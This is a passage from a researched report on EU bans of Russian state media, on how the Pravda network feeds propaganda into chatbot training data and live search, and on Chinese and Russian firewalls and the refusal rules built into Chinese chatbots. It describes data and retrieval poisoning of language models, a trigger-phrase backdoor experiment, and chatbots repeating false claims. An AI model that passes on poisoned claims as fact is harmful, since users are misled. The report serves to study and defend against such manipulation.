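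The surviving channels gained about 1,300 comments a day, while the banned ones lost about 12,500. Even if the ban caused the whole increase, it offset only about a tenth of the loss. Channels outside the sample may also have gained, and Golovchenko and colleagues did not estimate the net effect, but they think the ban probably disrupted pro-Kremlin YouTube overall. The Twitter and YouTube findings therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both are consistent with less pro-Russian activity after a ban, but they differ on whether other accounts or channels gained part of the audience.

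The difference may come from the audiences. The YouTube channels served Russian speakers, many of them presumably in Russia, although the researchers did not trace where commenters lived. Viewers who lost the state channel Rossiya 24 could turn to other pro-Kremlin channels with more than 100,000 subscribers each, and YouTube's recommendations may have led them there. French or German Twitter users who lost RT had fewer professional alternatives in their own language. The frequent posters whom Caesmann and colleagues studied mostly retold other people's stories, so losing a source made their work harder, while rival YouTube channels with their own presenters faced less competition after the ban.

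The kind of ban also matters. YouTube removed the videos for everyone, so regular viewers could no longer watch the originals on the site and had a reason to try other channels there. Twitter hid accounts only in the EU, so people elsewhere could still read RT and pass on its arguments. Golovchenko and colleagues saw no sign of substitution on Twitter, though this continued access might have made it easier. A regional ban also leaves an unaffected group for comparison, unlike a worldwide one. The researchers therefore treat the near-disappearance of comments as an effect of the ban, but the move to other channels only as a possible effect.

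Neither study followed people from one platform to another. *Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) came closer by tracking the links that members of 492 public Facebook groups in nine Western European countries shared in the three months before and after the ban. Most of the groups were far-right, anti-vaccine or focused on conspiracy theories, which made them a natural audience for Russian propaganda.

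Links to RT and Sputnik collapsed. Links to other pro-Russian websites stayed about the same, and the few small outlets that gained remained marginal. According to the paper's abstract, links to alternative platforms such as Telegram, Rumble and Odysee increased, but according to its results section, they were high throughout and did not rise because of the ban.

The kind of Telegram channel that people shared did change. Among the 50 most-linked channels, the number that carried pro-Russian claims about the war doubled from 7 to 14. The researchers classified all the channels by what they posted between 2 and 20 March, so the increase means that group members had turned to different channels. The ban did not necessarily cause this shift. The study has no comparison group outside the EU, and people in these groups would have had new reasons to look for pro-Russian views of the war even if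 RT had stayed online.

The shift was also modest. Among the 20 most popular channels in the German groups, those with pro-Russian content received an average of 187 shares after the ban, compared with 243 for all 20. Telegram blocked RT and Sputnik in most of the EU but left up other channels that made the same claims. Because a ban on named outlets misses such channels, Golovchenko and colleagues advise anyone planning one to include smaller and more extreme sources from the start, although a longer list would restrict more speech.

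### The free-expression dispute

The day before the ban took effect, the European Federation of Journalists called it "a complete break with democratic guarantees" and warned that censorship could backfire among people who followed the banned outlets. The General Court of the EU (2022) dismissed RT France's legal challenge that July, holding that the limits on the channel's freedom of expression were "appropriate and necessary" (quoted in Euronews, 2022). IEU Monitoring reported that the judges also reasoned that a temporary ban left the essence of that freedom intact.

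On the media-law blog Inforrm (2022), the legal scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof called the court's judgment a "deeply-problematic" use of free-expression principles. One difficulty is that the ban covers "any content" from the listed outlets, even an accurate weather report. The Council answers that the outlets are under the permanent control of the Russian leadership and act as instruments of the war, so the threat is the publisher rather than any single article. The exception for journalists softens the ban, and readers face no penalty for visiting the sites.

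The argument that the ban is temporary has weakened over time. Under the regulation, the ban should last until Russia ends its aggression and stops its propaganda against the EU. Both conditions depend on Moscow, and more than four years later the list of banned outlets is several times longer. The Court of Justice's ruling on the German bloggers also means that people with no connection to the Russian state can now face prison.

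Three Dutch internet providers challenged the ban on different grounds, arguing that as neutral carriers they had their own right to pass on information. Privacy-Web's *Europese rechter wijst nietigheidsactie over EU contentblokkade voor ISPs af* describes the measures as far-reaching, hasty and thinly justified. The General Court rejected the providers' case in March 2025. According to EU Law Live's *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* (2025), the judges assumed that such a right might exist but found that the ban met the four conditions for limiting it: it had a basis in law, respected the essence of the right, served a general interest and was proportionate.

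Proportionality depends partly on whether a measure works, and the evidence on that came after the 2022 judgment. The fall in pro-Russian tweets supports the EU's case. ISD's audit weakens it, because a block that fails in three-quarters of tests is hard to call necessary, though it also restricts people less than the law suggests. Most of the decline came from tweets that did not cite RT, a finding that both supporters and critics of the ban can use. People may have stopped writing these tweets because they had lost their source of stories, which is what the EU wanted, or because they feared that they might be next, in which case the ban silenced lawful opinion. Caesmann and colleagues raise both possibilities and cannot separate them. Among frequent posters, the fall came from those whose tweets had drawn the most attention, which fits either explanation because they had both the greatest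 need for material and the most reason to feel watched.

The same researchers tested whether the ban damages confidence in the EU's commitment to free speech. In July 2025 they recruited 900 people in Germany, France and Italy for an experiment with a preregistered main outcome. Everyone read short texts about EU humanitarian and financial aid to Ukraine, and a random half also read about the ban. Both groups then rated how well the EU protects freedom of speech and media independence.

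People who had read about the ban gave ratings about 0.09 standard deviations lower, a small difference that was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. It came mainly from the question on free speech. The text had no significant effect on trust in political institutions. The drop was clearest among the 182 people who placed themselves in the political centre, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and a group that small can easily produce a chance result. The experiment took place more than three years after the ban, so it measured how people responded to a reminder of it rather than how they felt when RT disappeared.

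## The Pravda network and chatbots that repeat blocked sources

Providers and platforms enforce the EU's ban by blocking specific addresses and accounts, so a copy of an RT article on an unfamiliar website usually gets through. A chatbot can then repeat the article's claims to someone who has never heard of the site. The Pravda network, which republishes Russian state media in bulk, is the best-known suspected source of such answers. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat its claims and whether its operators are targeting chatbots at all.

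### A publisher with almost no readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), a post for the Finnish company CheckFirst, counts 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. About 18,000 more appear every day.

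The Pravda sites copy all their articles from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, official websites and state media, especially the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's digital investigations team, notes that the network relies heavily on machine translation. This is probably how it can publish an edition in Irish.

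Few people read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the operators were probably targeting AI models instead of people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

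The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, with little visible effect. The network published 6.8 million articles in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, about 7% fewer per day.

### Training data and live search

Text can reach a chatbot's user in two ways, and training is the slower one. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save pages, copy a site into an archive such as Common Crawl. An AI developer removes duplicates and poor-quality pages from the archived text, then trains a model to predict each next word of what is left. Claims that recur in the text become more likely in the model's output. The model keeps no record of where it learned them, so it cannot reliably name the source.

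DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny part of an archive that saves roughly 2 billion pages a month. To see whether a model had absorbed Russian propaganda, the researchers tested Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B in the version not yet trained as a chatbot. When they gave it the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times.

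The same test found no evidence that the model had trained on a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Developers may have filtered them out. The test could not cover Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. So there is good evidence that one model trained on RT's text, but no evidence yet that Pravda's text has changed any model.

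DFRLab also warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model. That figure comes from an experiment that trained models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase, which is much easier than training them to express a particular opinion about a war.

The faster way is live search. When someone asks about recent events, the chatbot queries a search engine, adds passages from some of the results to the model's input, and writes an answer, usually with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An article published in the morning can reach a user by noon. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report for the British think tank Demos, call planting false material for chatbots to find "RAG poisoning".

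Search engines favour pages that other sites link to, and CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. A company can exclude a site from live search immediately, but removing the site's influence from a trained model is difficult.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread, including one that Zelenskyy had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app in Ukraine. Its analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

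Seven weeks after NewsGuard published these results, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 English prompts from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to Pravda sites. Most of the answers with those links warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

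The researchers attribute these links to "data voids", topics that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever else exists. Three of their prompts concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. For five prompts taken from NewsGuard's audit, 14 of 160 answers linked to it. For the last five, which concerned obscure details that matched Pravda stories, 20 of 160 answers did.

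Obscurity explains only part of the disagreement. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to elicit misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's publicity may also have improved the later results, because by April a search for the Truth Social story could turn up its debunking. When a reviewer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried that prompt and another from the audit, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checks.

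*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation, measured how often chatbots cite Russian state sources, whether or not they endorse them. ISD's analysts put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, using VPNs in Spain, France, Germany and Italy. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. It varied little by language. Only two links led to the Pravda network, so at least in this test it was a minor route for Russian state material. In one case, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

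The newest repeat tests use 2026 models. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. This time, none of the questions requested misinformation. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, under a strict standard. For example, NPR did not count as a debunk an answer in which Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

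NPR also found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. This is a concern because people see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

In *AI Manipulation*, Miller and colleagues tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. They found that 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that 52% refuted the claims and 31% used them without mentioning their source.

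The highest rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for risk. GDI deliberately based its questions on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media do not cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But when asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation, a sensible answer that still counts as repeating the claim. Mistral was asked the same question eight times and gave four different kinds of answer, from rejecting the claim to presenting it as fact.

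| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of prompts seeking misinformation | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from well-known claims to obscure ones | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state source |
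| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 recent claims, neutral and leading | 180 | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims absent from mainstream media | 256 | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

These rates do not form a trend, because the questions changed each time. They also say little about how often ordinary users get a misleading answer, which depends on how often they ask such questions:

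misleading share of all answers = share of questions on such topics × failure rate on those questions

If one question in 10,000 concerned an obscure Russian falsehood and chatbots failed on 30% of those, three answers in 100,000 would be misleading. The audits estimate only the failure rate. AI companies have the data on how often users ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish it in aggregated form.

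### State media in training data

The best evidence that state media changes models through training concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls, for text that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this text, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

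They then tested whether such text alters a model's answers by training copies of Llama 2 13B, a small downloadable model, on different Chinese texts: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other texts had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

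The effect varies by language because models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and Chinese and English share few of them. A question in Chinese draws more on what the model learned from Chinese text. State media is plentiful in that text, and censors have removed much of the criticism. The extra training also shifted answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and had a smaller effect in Korean.

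Commercial models follow the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to identical questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. The researchers also examined 37 countries where most of the world's speakers of the country's main language live. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

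Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated it on models from 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Newer models had also memorized more state-media phrases. The cross-country result is only a correlation, and it could arise because people write more kindly about their own government in their own language. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against that explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages shifted the model less than scripted news did. But outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without state media to see what would change.

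ISD's finding that language hardly mattered does not contradict this. It counted links, which come from live search, and tested only western European languages.

### Manipulation or by-product

Some Russian operators want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Bloomberg News later reviewed 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under US, UK and EU sanctions. beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, an extract from Bloomberg's report, describes plans for Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what people and chatbots learn about politics. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* reports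 that one planned database would have more than 200,000 pages and be used partly to train platforms such as ChatGPT. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes the leak is genuine.

The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) goes further and, in an AI-generated summary, lists the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs". Plans and screenshots cannot establish this influence, and contractors have a reason to exaggerate it to their clients.

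The Pravda network's purpose is less clear, and neither Dougan nor the agency is known to run it. Its sites give crawlers a directory of their pages, which makes them easy to archive, but ordinary news sites do this too. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots were probably not the original target. Alyukov and colleagues add that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Someone trying to exploit data voids would instead concentrate on obscure topics.

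Still, data voids and manipulation can both be part of the explanation. Reliable outlets cannot have covered an event that somebody has just invented, so anyone who invents a story also creates the data void it begins in.

Paywalls and crawler blocks widen the gaps in the sources chatbots can use. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found state-aligned media in 57% of chatbots' answers about global conflicts. It attributes this to leading newspapers in democracies usually charging for access or blocking AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey is free. Publishers have good commercial reasons to keep crawlers out, but the resulting commercial fragmentation favours propaganda. Censorship has a similar effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, points out that Russia suppresses material that contradicts the official line,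 so Russian-language web pages on those subjects disproportionately reflect the state's view.

On this evidence, state media's influence on chatbots through training data is mostly a by-product of governments controlling the press at home. Waight and colleagues write that the mechanism "does not necessarily require intent". Some operators are, however, trying to manipulate answers that draw on live search, and false claims get through, mainly when they are too new or obscure for reliable sources to have covered.

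### Whether the sanctions bind a chatbot

No ruling appears to settle whether the EU's ban on Russian outlets applies to a chatbot's answers. Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission in October 2025 to clarify the point. The Commission treats search engines as covered by the ban, and the Court of Justice defines "operator" broadly, which both suggest that the ban could apply to chatbots' answers too.

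The case for applying the ban is strongest when a chatbot finds an RT article through live search and links to it or reproduces a long passage, because it then acts much like a search engine. A paraphrase is harder to classify, because other people remain free to express the same opinions. A company could also argue that quoting RT to correct it resembles the journalism that the ban permits. When a claim comes from training data, the company may not know that a banned outlet was the source.

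The audits' references to "sanctioned" sources can mislead, because a sanctioned company's content is not necessarily banned. The measures against TigerWeb are of a kind that normally freezes a company's assets and stops Europeans from funding it. A link to a Pravda page probably breaches the broadcasting ban only if the page copies a banned outlet. ISD's 18% includes Russian state sources that the EU has not banned, so it is not a rate of lawbreaking.

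### What AI companies have changed

Most of the known changes fix individual answers. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had updated some of its responses, but objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. In ISD's test, Gemini was the only chatbot to refuse some of the loaded questions. Meta told NPR that it filters training data, and OpenAI says ChatGPT filters harmful content and the company works to detect covert campaigns. TildeOpen's developers describe their filtering in more detail. They screen Russian-language text for state propaganda, and cite Latvia's restrictions on Russian state media domains in support.

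GDI tried a broader remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, from 10 without the list to 13 with it, though a sample this small could hide a modest effect. Presumably the claims had already spread to sites not on the list. Filtering training data by domain has the same weakness, since only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

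## The Chinese and Russian firewalls and the audiences inside them

Ukraine and the EU closed particular channels to a foreign propagandist. The national firewalls of China and Russia block foreign news sites, social networks and messengers much more widely, so they stop honest newspapers as well as covert operations. Their effect on propaganda depends on how many people try to get past them and what those who succeed look for. The two best studies of this come from China and predate generative AI. Newer research covers the chatbots that people use inside the firewall.

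### How the filters work

China began building its system, known as the Great Firewall, in 1998. Most of the equipment sits at exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where Chinese networks meet foreign ones. If someone in Chengdu tries to open a banned foreign news site, the firewall can stop the attempt in three ways:

1. *A false address.* The phone first looks up the site's numerical address in the DNS, the system of resolvers that EU providers use to block RT. The firewall spots the banned name in the request and sends a false answer, which arrives before the real one. The phone then tries to connect to the wrong machine.
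2. *A blocked address.* Routers discard everything sent to the site's real address. Censors use this method sparingly, because many harmless sites can share one address.
3. *Inspection and a reset.* A browser encrypts the page itself but usually sends the site's name in readable form while it sets up the connection. The firewall scans for banned names and keywords. When it finds one, it sends forged messages that appear to come from the computers at either end, and both close the connection.

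A VPN hides the site's name, so the firewall also looks at the size and pattern of encrypted traffic. If a foreign server looks suspicious, the firewall connects to it as a VPN user would, and blocks it if it responds like a VPN. The firewall can also discard enough of the traffic to make the connection too slow to use.

Russia could not easily copy this design. Prospect's *Can Russia really disconnect from the rest of the digital world?* (2022) explains that three state-controlled companies carry China's international traffic, whereas Russian providers connect to the outside world in many places. Russia's largest exchange alone links about 500 providers. The Russian authorities tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 and failed. *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), a history of the restrictions by the exiled Russian news site Meduza,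 reports that the authorities responded with a 2019 law that put filtering equipment inside every provider's network. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls this equipment, known as TSPU ("technical means of countering threats").

The boxes can slow or block a service without the provider's involvement, and can cut connections in one region during a protest or a drone attack. Coverage is still uneven. OONI, which measures censorship with the help of volunteers, detected the 2026 block of Telegram on the largest Russian networks but not on every network it tested.

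Russia also controls access through its national DNS and through "white lists". Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that in February at least 13 sites, including YouTube, WhatsApp and The Moscow Times, vanished from the national DNS, which Russia runs in parallel with the international one. Anyone who relies on the national DNS cannot look up those sites. The white lists name the sites that stay available when the government restricts mobile internet. Unlike an ordinary firewall, a white list does not require the censor to find each forbidden site. Some banned sites began disguising themselves as permitted ones, and Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes the ministry's attempts to stop them.

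### What Russia blocks and what it offers instead

By November 2026, Russia had blocked or severely restricted most large Western social networks and messengers. The dates below come mainly from a list on SecurityLab, a Russian computer-security site.

| Service | Restrictions | Main domestic alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, X | Blocked in 2022 | VKontakte, Odnoklassniki |
| YouTube | Slowed from 2024, removed from the national DNS in February 2026 | VK Video, Rutube |
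| Signal, Discord, Viber | Blocked between August and December 2024 | Max |
| FaceTime | Blocked in December 2025 | Max |
| WhatsApp | Calls blocked in August 2025, officials confirmed a full block in February 2026 | Max |
| Telegram | Calls blocked in August 2025, wider restrictions from February 2026 | Max |

Official registers of blocked sites don't reliably show what people can reach. Russia added Bluesky, a small social network, to its register in April 2026. Two days later it decided to unblock the network, but OONI continued to find it blocked.

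Max is a messenger that also gives access to state services and digital documents. VK, the company whose social network Ukraine blocked in 2017, launched it in March 2025. To get people to install Max, the government requires phones sold in Russia to come with it and schools and universities to use it for their messages. Some people reported that they could not log in to the state services portal without it. Mobile operators have stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that experts warned in March that Max might be checking whether a phone was using a VPN, which Max denied.

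In April, the Warsaw think tank OSW judged in *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) that Max had failed to become popular. It argued that people had registered because they had to, but used the app little because they feared surveillance. That judgment soon looked premature, because survey data from the research firm Mediascope put the number of people using Max in June at 86.2 million, more than used Telegram (Proskura, 2026, *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*).

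Other audience figures differ, partly because they measure different things. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (2026) counts people who opened an app on an Android phone at least once a month. Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) counts people who used an app on a given day.

| Messenger | Monthly Android users, September 2025 to September 2026 | Daily users in May 2026, with change since January |
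|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 91 million to 114 million | 40.2 million (−49%) |
| WhatsApp | 82 million to 58 million | 25.6 million (−43%) |
| Max | Not given | 68.6 million (+37%) |

Telegram use appears to be growing in one column and falling sharply in the other. Both could be right if people kept the app but opened it less often, since they now need a VPN to reach it. Ukrainians near Crimea did much the same in 2017, when most kept logging in to VKontakte but posted far less. Telegram may also have recovered some daily users after May. The 114 million figure is still suspiciously high for a country of about 146 million people, where many own iPhones. Some Russians now keep separate phones for state apps and blocked ones, according to the Reuters report *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (Ynetnews, 2026). A count of devices would include those people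 twice.

Max's figures need similar caution. Antipov reports 87 million *daily* users in June, more than Mediascope counted over the whole month. Vedomosti's *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 млн пользователей* (2026) reports more than 90 million daily users by October. Both daily figures are presumably the company's own counts and may include people abroad, young children and duplicate accounts.

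### Free VPNs for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people behind a firewall gain access to blocked sites. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, gave some of them free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall, and followed them for 18 months. They encouraged some of the students with access to read blocked foreign news by sending newsletters and offering paid quizzes whose answers were on the foreign sites. Students without the tool served as the comparison group.

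Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. The tool was free and already set up, so cost and technical difficulty cannot explain this. Most of the students either did not know what they were missing or did not expect it to be worth reading.

The encouragement changed students' reading habits, and those who had received it kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, which suggests that they had come to value it. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy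 and government. Lantern, which makes a tool for bypassing censorship and summarizes research on it, reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile of the measured outcomes overall, which is a substantial but limited effect for reading the news.

The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang combined this weak transmission with the low demand for foreign news in a simple model, and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained uncensored access.

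Students at leading universities are probably more curious about foreign affairs than most people, so demand among the wider public may be lower still. People also have fewer reasons to leave the Chinese internet than the Russian one. Prospect notes that China invested in domestic services that most users prefer to foreign ones. It also cites earlier research by Harsh Taneja and Angela Xiao Wu, who argued that people everywhere gravitate to content in their own language. Machine translation has since made foreign sites much easier to read, which may weaken the language explanation.

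### The sudden loss of Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), showed that the block led people to bypass the firewall. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China in one day, according to Lantern's summary. An estimated 53% of active Instagram users in China, or 8 to 16 million people, kept using it.

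Once they had a VPN, they could also reach every other blocked site, which Hobbs and Roberts call a "gateway effect". New Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The newcomers had little interest in politics at first, and about 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport. Within two days, Lantern reports, they were discussing Hong Kong about as often as established Chinese Twitter users. One of the researchers told the Open Technology Fund, which finances tools against censorship, that views of Chinese Wikipedia's pages on Tiananmen Square also jumped.

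However, the gateway effect was small, and most people who bypassed the firewall apparently wanted only to use Instagram. According to Lantern, about 0.026% of Chinese internet users, or roughly 170,000 people, were on Twitter before the block. The number who tweeted with their location switched on then rose by about 30%. If all Chinese use of Twitter rose at the same rate, about 50,000 more people would have used it, compared with the millions who returned to Instagram.

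Chen and Yang's students had a VPN but no reason to use it, whereas Instagram's users looked for one because the app was blocked. In both cases, a habit or a prompt mattered more than whether a VPN was available. The motive can also come from something other than a block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the pandemic also led people to bypass the firewall and come across sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

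Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest when censors suddenly block something people use every day. China has mostly avoided this since, because it blocked most foreign services before they became popular there. Russia is now blocking popular services on a vast scale, and OSW estimates that at least 40% of Russians use VPNs. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that the daily audiences of Instagram and Discord grew in early 2026, years after Russia blocked them, which suggests a gateway effect. People who turn on a VPN for Telegram may be leaving it on, although the figures cannot prove that this caused the growth.

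The Russian authorities had blocked 469 VPNs by February. In April more than 20 large Russian services, including the state bank Sberbank and the online shop Ozon, began restricting customers who connected through a VPN, on the government's instructions. After September's parliamentary elections ten VPN services reported tighter blocking in a single week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026), and the next three-year budget sets aside almost 60 billion roubles for filtering. Because users have to keep turning their VPN off and on to reach their bank, the restrictions make VPNs as inconvenient to use as Ukraine made VKontakte.

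### Chatbots inside the firewall

Like a firewall, a chatbot can keep information from people, but it doesn't have to block anything to do so. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) distinguishes "hard" chokepoints, which openly remove information, from "soft" ones, which steer people away from it without their noticing. It lists AI models under both headings. Users can tell from a refusal that something is off limits, but not from an answer that fits the government's line.

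Chinese rules require chatbots to refuse some political questions and give acceptable answers to others. Under the government's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, chatbots offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. A technical standard from February 2024 added numerical tests, for which developers had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

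*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compares how four Chinese models and five American ones responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked many times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more errors. DeepSeek had the highest error rate, at 22%, and no American model exceeded 10%.

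Chinese state media in the training data, discussed in the previous section, could explain part of the gap. But the Chinese models were also more restrictive when asked in English, and their English training data would have come from a wider range of sources. This suggests that they were deliberately adjusted after initial training. The comparison included models as old as Llama 2, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

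For someone in China, the errors are probably worse than the refusals. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment had to be prompted to look for foreign news. A user who gets a refusal can at least suspect that there is something to look for, but a user who gets a fluent false answer has no such clue. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with chatbots, so this is a guess about how people would react.

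### What censored users say

Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025), in *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, asked people who had lived with censorship how it relates to influence operations. They surveyed 384 people and interviewed 30, including seven who described China and six who described Iran. Among survey respondents who said censorship had affected them heavily, 62% said they often or always encountered false information, compared with 19% of those who had felt little effect. In the heavily affected group, 44% said they often evaded censorship to check a claim, compared with 7% of the other group.

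The interviews suggest several ways censorship and influence operations could support each other. After a censor removes independent reports, an influence operation can spread the same false story through three or four seemingly unrelated outlets, so readers who compare sources find that they agree. Pro-government accounts also disrupt critical discussions or draw attention to trivial news. One interviewee said that in Iran, "influence operations always go hand in hand with censorship". Governments can also cite foreign operations to justify more censorship, an argument that one interviewee with experience of China accepted.

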